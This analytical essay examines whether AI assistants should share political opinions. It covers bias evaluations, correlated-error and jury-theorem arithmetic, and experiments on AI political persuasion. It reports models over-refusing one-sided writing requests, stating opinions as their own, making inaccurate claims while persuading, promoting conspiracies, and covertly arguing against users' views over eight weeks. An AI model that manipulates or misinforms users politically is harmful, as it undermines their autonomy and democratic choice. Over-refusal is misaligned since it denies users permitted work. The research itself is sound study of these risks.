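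#### "I have no opinion"

This is the riskiest of the three replies, although OpenAI approves a version of it for a question about affirmative action. OpenAI also approves "I don't have personal political beliefs" as part of an answer to a user who asks which of two presidents the assistant prefers. These replies are defensible if "opinion" means a conviction reached by reflection and cared about. But many users would also take them to mean that the assistant's answers favour neither side, which is false on some issues. For example, the reply would mislead a Grok user about how Grok answers questions on a third legal gender.

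The assistant may also be unable to check whether its claim to have no opinion is true. Törnberg and Schimmel warn that what models report about themselves can differ from the computations that produce their answers. If a developer trains a model to say "I have no opinion," the model will say it whether or not its answers lean politically.

#### "I would rather not say"

This reply doesn't deny anything. It is close to what a tactful doctor would say and fits Anthropic's request for professional reticence. The reply is accurate if the model would take the same side however the user phrased the question.

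If an assistant wouldn't answer a political question consistently, saying "I would rather not share my opinion" misleads users by suggesting that it is withholding a settled view. A user might then try to work out what the assistant really thinks, and treat an answer given after an hour of pressure as a confession, even though a slightly different question could have produced the opposite answer. The phrase "I would rather" also presents a company's policy as the assistant's personal preference.

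#### A balanced summary

The assistant can instead set out both sides without mentioning that the user asked for its view. This says nothing false about the assistant, and it may satisfy a user who mainly wanted to understand the issue. It misleads if the summary is slanted, or if the user takes it to mean that the assistant thinks the two sides are equally strong. OpenAI's other approved answer on affirmative action makes the second misreading easy, because it begins "I believe that it's a complex topic".

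Leaving out a political lean can also be a lie of omission under OpenAI's definition. If a model took the same side of an issue in nearly every test, a user relying on its summary would probably want to know. There is much less to disclose if the lean is tiny or changes with the phrasing of the question.

A better reply would describe what the assistant does without claiming that it has or lacks opinions. It could say "I don't take sides on this question" and then give the balanced summary. This answers the user's question, doesn't hint at a secret opinion and is compatible with all three accounts of what a model has. But the statement is true only if the assistant doesn't take sides in practice.

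### How well do models follow the rule?

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) includes a direct test of this. The company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 Thinking then graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
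- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

The three most common faults were stating opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and amplifying the user's slant. Unjustified refusals were rare. OpenAI's models were therefore better at discussing politics than at keeping their own opinions out of it. The older model o3 had the worst overall bias score, 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias, but charged prompts produced more, especially liberal ones, which matches the one-sided agreement Chalkidis later found on immigration.

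OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most people ask ChatGPT about other things. If one answer in a hundred were political, it would allow for bias in up to 1% of political answers. OpenAI wrote the rules, trained the models and supplied the grader, so it could have missed any bias that its models and its grader share.

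*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside researchers, tested whether models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google follow their developers' written rules. The researchers generated 20 test prompts for each of more than 100 statements in the companies' documents, then had each company's own model judge whether its models' responses complied. Anthropic's models complied in about 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation.

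These percentages are rough. The AI judges sometimes applied rules too literally, for instance by marking models down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency. The models are also several generations old, and the tests of Anthropic's models used its 2023 constitution rather than the current one, which includes a request for professional reticence.

Newer results suggest that assistants now rarely state opinions openly, and the Princeton test of ChatGPT's voting advice found the same for endorsements of candidates. When asked for its opinion in neutral terms with Chalkidis's natural prompts, GPT 5.4 mini gave answers that averaged within 0.02 points of neutral on four of the six subjects. On the other two, it leaned 0.30 points towards urgent action on climate change and 0.26 points towards Ukraine on the war there.

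A model can also be too reticent. OpenAI wants its assistant to write one-sided material for anyone who asks, but the model behind ChatGPT failed to write a supportive text about one time in six when the Swedish prompts called a proposal a good idea.

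## Why might one adviser to millions be worse than millions of advisers?

The scale rationale contains three separate worries about an assistant that shares its political opinions with everyone.

One risk is directional shift. If an assistant told every user that taxes should be higher, average opinion might move that way, even if people still disagreed with each other as much as before.

Another reason is homogenisation. An assistant that recommended moderate taxes to everyone might draw socialists and libertarians towards the middle without changing the average, so polls that report only averages would not show the effect.

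The last worry is that whoever sets the assistant's views gains some power to move public opinion, even if they never use it. A company could keep those views centrist for years, and a new owner could then change them in an afternoon.

Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. A perfectly centrist assistant would avoid pushing opinion to one side, but it could still make people's opinions more alike, and its developer could still change its position later.

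### Why independent errors cancel

Suppose a million people each ask a different adviser by what percentage a rent cap would reduce the number of flats to let. The answers are typically wrong by about 5 percentage points. If the advisers make their mistakes independently, the high guesses offset the low ones, and the average answer is much closer to the truth than most individual answers. If everyone asks the same adviser, they all get the same mistake, and averaging their answers doesn't help.

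Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Let s be the standard deviation of an adviser's error, which is roughly its typical size, and let s² be its variance. Let r be the correlation between two advisers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the average of N errors is the sum of N individual variances and N(N−1) terms for the pairs, each equal to rs², divided by N²:

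variance of the average error = [Ns² + N(N−1)rs²] / N² = s²[(1−r)/N + r]

As N grows, the (1−r)/N term shrinks towards zero, but the r term stays the same. With s = 5 points and N = 1,000,000, the standard deviation of the average error is 0.005 points when r = 0 and about 2.24 points when r = 0.2. A fairly weak correlation makes the average nearly 450 times less precise, and consulting another million advisers would barely improve it.

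Rearranging the formula shows that N correlated advisers are equivalent to N/(1+(N−1)r) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/r. At r = 0.2, a million advisers are equivalent to about five independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found the same kind of limit for information sources in general.

AI models seem especially prone to making the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human readers had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but the expected number was less than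 one if their errors had been independent. The majority answer was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% expected from independent judges.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an even higher correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Neither researcher tested political opinions, and newer models may differ, but the results suggest that asking a second assistant is often a poor check on the first.

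Spiro's human figures also show that r = 0 is the wrong baseline. People already read the same newspapers and repeat the same rumours, so their average error is probably closer to the 2.24 points in the example than to 0.005. If everyone relied on assistants that were individually as accurate as people but had errors correlated at 0.77, the average error would roughly double, to about 4.4 points. That is bad, but a much smaller increase than the comparison with perfectly independent advisers suggests.

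The same arithmetic applies to political leans, even on questions with no correct answer, if an adviser's lean is measured as the difference between their view and the public's average view. The independent leans of a million advisers, some in each direction, would almost cancel out, while nothing would offset the lean of a single shared adviser. But this assumes the advisers' leans average zero. If most members of a profession lean the same way, adding more members won't cancel the lean they share.

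### A simple model of influence

The variance formula describes the advice but not how people respond to it. A simple assumption is that everyone moves part of the way towards the adviser. Let x be a person's view on a scale from 0 to 100, m the adviser's position, and w the weight the person gives the adviser, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its view completely). Then:

new view = (1−w)x + wm

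If everyone gives the adviser's view m a weight of w, the mean view moves by w(m − mean). The gap between any two people's views shrinks to 1 − w times its former size, whatever the adviser's view, because m cancels when one person's new view is subtracted from the other's. The table shows five people who give the adviser a weight of 0.1.

| | Before | After advice from 70 | After advice from 50 |
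|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 20 | 25 | 23 |
| Person B | 40 | 43 | 41 |
| Person C | 50 | 52 | 50 |
| Person D | 60 | 61 | 59 |
| Person E | 80 | 79 | 77 |
| Mean | 50 | 52 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 20 | 18 | 18 |

The adviser at 70 moves the mean by 2 points. The adviser at 50, the exact centre, doesn't change the mean but reduces the spread just as much.

If this happened ten times, the standard deviation would fall from 20 to about 7. Real people probably wouldn't move this far, because their friends, habits and experience pull them back. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a well-known model by Friedkin and Johnsen that allows for this by giving each person a lasting attachment to their original opinion. If that attachment is three times as strong as the adviser's pull, people end up a quarter of the way from their original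 view to the adviser's. With the adviser at 70, the mean would settle at 55 and the standard deviation at 15, so people would still disagree, but less than before.

The assumption that the assistant takes the same position with everyone is less well supported. Models often answer self-described conservatives and progressives differently. If an assistant told each user exactly what they already thought, m would equal x and nobody's views would change. If it exaggerated each user's view, the spread of views would grow.

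Tomašev and colleagues model personal assistants of this kind. In their equation, the user also moves towards the assistant's position, which is the assistant's running estimate of the user's own past values. The main danger in their model is that when circumstances change, the assistant pulls its user back towards outdated views, and the user keeps trusting it because the two still agree. Homogenisation therefore depends on how much of the advice is the same for everyone, although *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that AI advice made people's choices more alike even when the AI was telling them what they wanted to hear.

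### The power to choose the adviser's position

In this model, whoever sets the assistant's position, m, can move the average view of everyone who listens. With a weight of 0.1, changing m by 10 points changes the average by 1 point. The developer can make this change for all users at once. Each user sees only their own conversations, so they may not realise that everyone else's answers have changed too.

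OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because doing so would leave OpenAI "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Giving hundreds of millions of people a verdict on abortion would put the company in much the same position.

But reticence doesn't remove the worry, because a company that can tell its assistant to stay quiet about abortion still has the power to make it speak. A better remedy is an outside check on the people who write the rules. The Oversight Board demands one for Anthropic in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. It blames social media scandals on companies' incentives to let their platforms operate freely and show users whatever holds their attention. An AI company with good intentions today could face similar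 incentives later.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved a theorem that supports the idea of wise crowds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its assumptions. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Voters judge independently, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

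The assumption of independence is very hard to satisfy. Voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they saw the same misleading evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible. It prefers versions of the theorem in which even an enormous majority is only as reliable as the evidence and other influences its members share. An assistant that most voters consulted would be one of these influences.

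In a classic model of an opinion leader, each voter copies the leader's judgment with some probability, and even a fairly small amount of copying can make the majority much less reliable. Suppose the leader and every voter would each be right 60% of the time on their own. When the leader is wrong, so is everyone who copies, and only 60% of the remaining voters are right. In a very large group, those correct voters form a majority only if fewer than one in six people copy. If more do, the majority is wrong whenever the leader is, and its reliability falls from near certainty to 60%, even if most voters still think for themselves.

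*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) models people who repeatedly average their opinions with those of their neighbours. It shows that everyone in a large society converges on the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential member vanishes as the society grows. One doctor's influence on national opinion does vanish as the population grows, but an assistant keeps its influence if the same share of people consult it, however large the country is.

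In experiments, the researcher Damon Centola and colleagues found that discussion improved everyone's judgment in groups where members had equal influence, but that opinion leaders could undo the benefit, according to Government Executive's *Groups Are Often Smarter Without ‘Opinion Leaders’* (2017).

However, opinion leaders are not always harmful. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that their presence does not automatically destroy the independence the theorem requires, and that deferring to them can make individuals more competent. In the example above, any voter who was right only 60% of the time would do better to copy a leader who was right 90% of the time.

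#### What disagreement reveals

People who rely on one adviser also can't see disagreement between advisers, which is a clue that a question is hard. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Before seeing the votes, a user should expect the majority to be right about 94% of the time. If the vote is 8–6, the figure drops to about 85%, and the user has good reason to be more careful. A single confident answer gives no such warning. Agreement between several assistants may not be much better, because users can't tell from the votes whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong.

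Disagreement can also alarm people unnecessarily. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each 90% accurate, the majority will almost certainly be right, but at least two will dissent about 61% of the time. Someone who took any split as a sign of ignorance would often reject good advice.

#### Questions without a correct answer

Condorcet's theorem applies only if one option is correct, which is a problem for anyone who uses it to defend political reticence. The theorem fits factual questions best, but OpenAI asks for reticence on questions such as euthanasia, where many people doubt that there is a correct answer.

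The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to extend the theorem. The first is that there may be moral facts for voters to get right, including standards that a society has constructed for itself. The second is that each voter may be judging which option serves their own interests, a question that can have a correct answer even if the wider political question doesn't. If a shared assistant misjudged who would gain from a tax reform, it could lead a majority to vote against their own interests.

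An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute objects more broadly to treating democracy as the sum of views that people form alone. It argues that people form their views in families, churches, movements and parties, which compete for power and strike bargains. One of its examples is the dispute over an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors, patients and donor families argued for a decade before reaching a compromise that most of them could accept.

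Averaging their initial opinions would not have produced the working relationships that made this compromise possible. If the essay is right, relying on a shared adviser has a drawback that neither the variance formula nor the jury theorem accounts for, even if the adviser has no political lean. People who take their political questions to an assistant may spend less time arguing with each other.

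### Mill's case for diversity of opinion

The British philosopher John Stuart Mill defended disagreement in *On Liberty* (1859) with arguments that do not rely on votes or averages. An unpopular opinion may be true, and people who silence it assume they cannot be wrong. More often, he thought, the popular and unpopular opinions each contain part of the truth. Even when the popular opinion is entirely true, people who never have to defend it forget the reasons for it and come to hold it as a prejudice.

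An assistant that states an opinion doesn't silence anyone, so Mill's argument against censorship doesn't apply directly. But he also feared that social pressure would make people alike without any censor, and the influence model shows how unpopular opinions could become rarer. Suppose a population's views follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. About 2.3% of people are above 90. If the standard deviation falls by 10%, to 18, only about 1.3% are, a drop of more than 40%. Some extreme opinions are cruel or foolish, so this isn't purely a loss, but Mill argued that nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones a society will later need.

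Some modern evidence suggests that a dissenting voice is useful. In the experiment reported in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people received advice from several AIs at once. Even one dissenting AI made them less likely to conform and encouraged them to reconsider their judgments.

Mill's argument doesn't clearly favour an assistant that withholds its opinions. He wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who actually believed them, because a summary by someone else tends to be weaker. An even-handed assistant that argues every side on request gives people a good summary, but they still don't hear from anyone who believes it. Several assistants that openly held different opinions might be closer to what he wanted, as long as people listened to more than one. His argument counts most strongly against one assistant, or several very similar ones, giving everyone the same opinion.

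### How large could the effect be?

A rough estimate of an assistant's effect on average opinion is its reach, meaning the share of people it advises on the subject, multiplied by the average shift among them. All the numbers in this example are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy:

- The assistant has 500 million weekly users, which fits OpenAI's mention of systems with hundreds of millions.
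- In a given week, 1% of users ask for an opinion on the same political issue.
- The assistant gives all of them the same opinion instead of declining.
- They move towards it by an average of 2 points on a 100-point scale.
- The change lasts, and no other influence offsets it.

Under these assumptions, 5 million people move by 2 points each, which shifts the average of all 500 million users by 0.02 points, too little for any poll to detect. The total shift is still 2,500 times that of a doctor who moves each of 2,000 patients by 2 points.

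The total effect also depends on whether the same people ask each week. If a different 1% of users asked every week, half of all users would have changed their views after 50 weeks, and the average would have shifted by 1 point. If the same 1% kept asking, the effect would be much smaller, because the other 99% would never hear the opinion.

A shift of 1 point could decide a close vote. If a population's views follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 20, moving everyone by 1 point would turn a tie into a result of about 52% to 48%. Most votes aren't that close, though, and people rarely choose a party because of one issue. The assistant's users are also spread across many countries, so the effect on any election would depend on how many people in that country used it.

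The estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions. If one user in a thousand asked, instead of one in a hundred, the effect would be ten times smaller. If half of each shift also faded before the vote, it would be twenty times smaller. Experiments can measure the average shift, but that number is of little use unless we also know how many people ask and how long the shift lasts.

### Broadcasters and textbooks have scale too

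A television network can already reach much of a country in one evening, and a popular textbook can shape a generation's view of its history. Large newspapers endorse candidates, and they would have to stop if scale alone were a reason to withhold political opinions.

One reply is that people have long worried about these influences too. Britain requires broadcasters to be duly impartial on political matters, although newspapers may take sides. Mill opposed general state education because he thought it would mould people "to be exactly like one another". He accepted state schools only as one of many competing experiments.

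Another reply is that opponents can see and answer a broadcast or a textbook, but not a private conversation with an assistant. The assistant can also respond to a user's particular doubts, which no broadcaster can do, so users might give its opinions more weight. But users can interrupt and argue with an assistant, which might reduce that weight.

These replies show that assistants differ from older media, but not that scale alone justifies withholding opinions. People tolerate a partisan newspaper with millions of readers largely because they can buy another that disagrees with it. The argument from scale is therefore stronger when the available assistants are more alike. If Kohli's and Spiro's findings about shared errors also hold for political judgments, users have less choice than they might expect from the number of brands. A developer could respond by keeping its assistant's opinions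 private, but more variety among assistants would also address the problem.

### A shared adviser that is right helps everyone

Independent errors cancel only if they are scattered around the truth. If people share a mistake, asking more of them doesn't correct it. Suppose the public overestimates the share of government spending that goes to foreign aid by an average of 10 percentage points. If everyone gives an accurate assistant's estimate a weight of 0.3 and their own 0.7, the average error falls to 7 points. People's views also become more alike, but few would object when the belief that spreads is true.

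This is a good objection, but a shared adviser can be more accurate than the typical person and still make the group less accurate. In the earlier example, each person's typical error was 5 points, and with a correlation of 0.2 the error of the average was 2.24 points. Suppose an assistant has a typical error of 3 points. Each person has good reason to copy its answer, because their own typical error would fall from 5 points to 3. But if everyone copies it, the error of the average rises from 2.24 points to 3. An assistant with a typical error of 2 points would make both the individuals and the average more accurate. Elections depend on the group's judgment, so a political adviser should have to be more accurate than the group's average.

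A shared adviser may also lead people to agree before they are right. *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles* (2025) simulates people who learn from each other, from the truth and from a shared AI oracle. When everyone could consult the oracle, polarisation disappeared. But when people always took its opinion into account, they first converged on its position and only gradually moved towards the truth, so they took longer to reach it. The delay largely disappeared when people listened to the oracle only if its opinion was fairly close to their own.

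On factual questions, the objection mostly supports what developers already want, which is for their assistants to correct even widely shared mistakes. It gives much less support to sharing opinions on euthanasia or abortion. An economist can check an estimate of foreign aid spending against the accounts, but nobody has a comparable way to check an assistant's view of euthanasia. If that view were mistaken, the people who disagreed with it would be best placed to notice, and a persuasive assistant would reduce their number.

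## How far can an assistant that takes a side move political views?

An AI that argues for a political position can move people by about 10 points on a 100-point scale in a single conversation. But when researchers had an everyday assistant argue for a position over eight weeks, its users' views hardly changed. Both findings come from large experiments, so the argument from scale depends a lot on which experiment's AI is more like an assistant with opinions of its own.

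In most of the experiments, researchers measure people's views, randomly assign some of them to talk with an AI that argues for one side, and then measure everyone's views again. They usually tell the AI to persuade, so the results show how much an assistant could change people's views if it tried. An assistant that only gave its opinion when asked would probably change them less.

### One persuasive conversation

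The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), collected 76,977 sets of answers from British adults. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) gives the number of participants as more than 42,000. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues and were balanced between left-wing and right-wing positions. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their pay, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

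People who talked to the most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, ended up 11.8 points closer to its side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The difference was 10.5 points for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok 3. Hackenburg and colleagues found that reading a 200-word message by an earlier GPT-4o shifted views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by 2.9 points more. A month later, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a 9-point shift would have shrunk to between 3 and 4 points.

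Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Giving the model information about the participant, the technique many people fear most, added 0.4 points. A developer's training choices therefore seem to matter more than the information its assistant has about each user.

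#### The trade-off with accuracy

The most persuasive tactic was to supply a lot of information. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Emotional stories and appeals to the participant's moral values worked less well. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

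Many of the extra claims were wrong. An AI fact-checker rated 81% of claims across all the conversations as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at first by 26.5 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in a typical conversation.

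The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes may run out of good ones.

A developer could therefore insist on accuracy and give up some persuasive power. In experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI could increase belief in conspiracy theories about as readily as reduce it. Telling the model to provide only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting them. This is reassuring about conspiracy theories, which have few true facts to support them, but less so about taxes or immigration, where an assistant could make a strong one-sided case using only true statements.

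### Candidates and ballot measures

People might be more attached to a candidate than to an opinion about a policy. Lin and colleagues tested this before the 2024 US presidential election, in an experiment described by Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. They randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to talk with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI, which was told to be respectful and stick to facts. Participants knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

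According to AEI, a US think tank, Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris AI moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of political advertisements in the two previous elections. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Harris supporters moved just over 2 points towards Trump. About a third of the overall effect remained a month later.

These are shifts in how strongly people preferred a candidate, so a 3.9-point shift doesn't mean 3.9% of them changed their vote. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 on the scale still firmly prefers Trump.

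The effects were larger elsewhere. Voters in Canada and Poland moved by about ten points before their 2025 national elections, and so did people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Few people have a settled view on psychedelics, which explains the Massachusetts result. Americans knew Trump very well by 2024, which may be why they moved less than Canadians and Poles.

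As in the British study, factual claims and evidence persuaded people best but were not always correct. Across countries and models, the AIs made substantially more inaccurate claims when they supported right-leaning candidates. An assistant that took sides might therefore misinform users more when it favoured one side than the other, even if its developer told it to be truthful.

### Biased assistants that people could question freely

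An opinionated assistant wouldn't normally set out to convert its users. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing this situation. It gave each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than today's. Participants didn't know that their assistant might be biased. They had to send it at least three messages but could ask whatever they liked.

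In the first task, people used the assistant to learn about two obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. Democrats who discussed a conservative cause with the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of moving further towards it, compared with Democrats who used the neutral model. Republicans who discussed a conservative cause with the liberal model moved away from it. But the liberal model moved people no further than the neutral model did towards causes that liberals usually support, because the neutral model already moved both parties towards them.

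In the second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Democrats advised by the conservative model moved an average of 5.7% of the budget away from education and gave 5.5% more to veterans. Republicans advised by the liberal model took 6.6% away from public safety and gave 5.0% more to education.

In the first task, only about 6% of people asked for the assistant's opinion. Most started by asking what the subject was, so much of the influence must have come from how the model described it. In the budget task, 48% asked what the assistant thought of their plan. People who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't, although people who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

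Fisher and colleagues measured views immediately after each conversation, so they could not tell how long the changes lasted. People are also easier to persuade on obscure subjects. Still, the experiment shows that an assistant can sway people from the opposite party without being told to win an argument.

### Newer models and real actions

Models have become more persuasive since these studies. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no evidence that a conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. A year later, three members of the same team, Chen, Kalla and Le, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. Their paper, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.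 Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

AI can now be more persuasive than expert humans too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested models against elite debaters, including four world champions. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the models moved people's views about 5 points more than the debaters and professional canvassers did. These were text conversations, which particularly favor models because they can produce a lot of information quickly.

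People might report a new opinion without acting on it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a non-political one. The approaches that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures.

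The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among people who did not. An assistant could therefore affect an election by getting sympathetic people to vote, even if it changed nobody's mind. But signing a petition takes less effort than voting, and these experiments can't show whether the same methods would get people to vote.

### Eight weeks of everyday use

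In all these experiments, the researchers made sure the conversation happened. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) largely left that to the users. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to the assistant. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option.

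The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people had an assistant that briefly argued against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.
- 1,106 people had the ordinary assistant throughout.
- 632 people had the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

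The researchers chose basic income because they expected views on it to be easy to change. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, politicians in both parties have supported similar ideas, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money.

They measured support with three questions and expressed the effects in standard deviations of people's answers. They also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical ballot proposal. The table shows how far each method moved people towards the side the assistant argued for, compared with people who received no persuasion.

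| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in support (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in imaginary vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for the covert effect rules out an average larger than about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The interval for the imaginary vote is less reassuring because it rules out a shift of 5 points but includes shifts of 2 or 3 points, as well as no shift.

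#### How often the subject came up

The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the first group's conversations. After five weeks, a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and suggested questions about money, to create more chances for the topic to come up. Even so, 40% of the first group never saw a mention.

The rarity of the arguments explains only part of the covert assistant's weak effect. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the assistant affected only people who heard such an argument, its effect on them was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. People not hearing an argument therefore accounts for roughly a factor of two in the tenfold gap between the covert method and the open conversation.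 The remaining factor of about five comes from the covert arguments having less effect on the people who heard them.

Having more persuasive conversations did not seem to shift people's views further either. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many chances each person would give the assistant to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted chances had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views did not move any further.

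### Why daily use differs from a paid conversation

One reason is attention. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in a typical open one. In the British study, models were most persuasive when they filled long conversations with facts, which an assistant can't easily do while helping someone plan a holiday. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. If AI's arguments are nearly free, most of the $48 to $75 must be spent on reaching people.

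A developer has an advantage over a campaign here, because hundreds of millions of people already open its assistant every week. But users choose what to ask about. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 0.04% of conversations were about abortion and 0.3% were about immigration. They also cite Anthropic's figures for American users of Claude in late September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections, which show that 0.01% of conversations included a request for a voting recommendation. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would ask for one about every 19 years.

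Broader political subjects come up much more often. About 5.75% of those Claude conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, which is roughly one every two weeks for the same user. An assistant that gave its opinion on everything would therefore have far more opportunities to influence views than one that promoted a single cause.

Vargiu and Nai point out that real political environments are full of competing messages, and that people can ignore the ones they dislike. Someone who hears a good argument for basic income on Monday may hear a friend ridicule the idea on Tuesday. In most experiments, researchers measure opinions before participants have had time to hear opposing views.

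The effects also fade. The covert effect was about 0.10 standard deviations among people whose conversations had given the assistant an opening to bring up basic income within a day of the final survey, and about 0.06 among those with an opening in the previous week. The researchers did not assign people to these groups at random, so the comparison is only suggestive. Better evidence comes from an earlier test on the same platform, in which they paid people to discuss social media with an assistant. One version of the assistant praised social media's effects on mental health, and the other gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved views by 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later. After nine weeks the effect was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

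This makes the tenfold gap somewhat misleading. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had heard their last argument days or weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect faded as GPT-4o's did in Britain, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 standard deviations after a month. That would be four times the covert effect. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later that could have checked this, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

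### What a small effect means for a close election

Suppose a referendum with 10 million voters would otherwise be tied, but a third of them use the same assistant and it persuades 1% of those users to switch sides. About 33,000 votes would change, creating a winning margin of about 67,000. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

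But their 1-point estimate doesn't apply directly to this example. Their assistant argued against whatever each person already believed, which would pull supporters and opponents towards each other. An assistant with one opinion would argue the same side to everyone, including the many users who already agreed and had little room to move. They also expect smaller effects on polarised issues, where more people have made up their minds.

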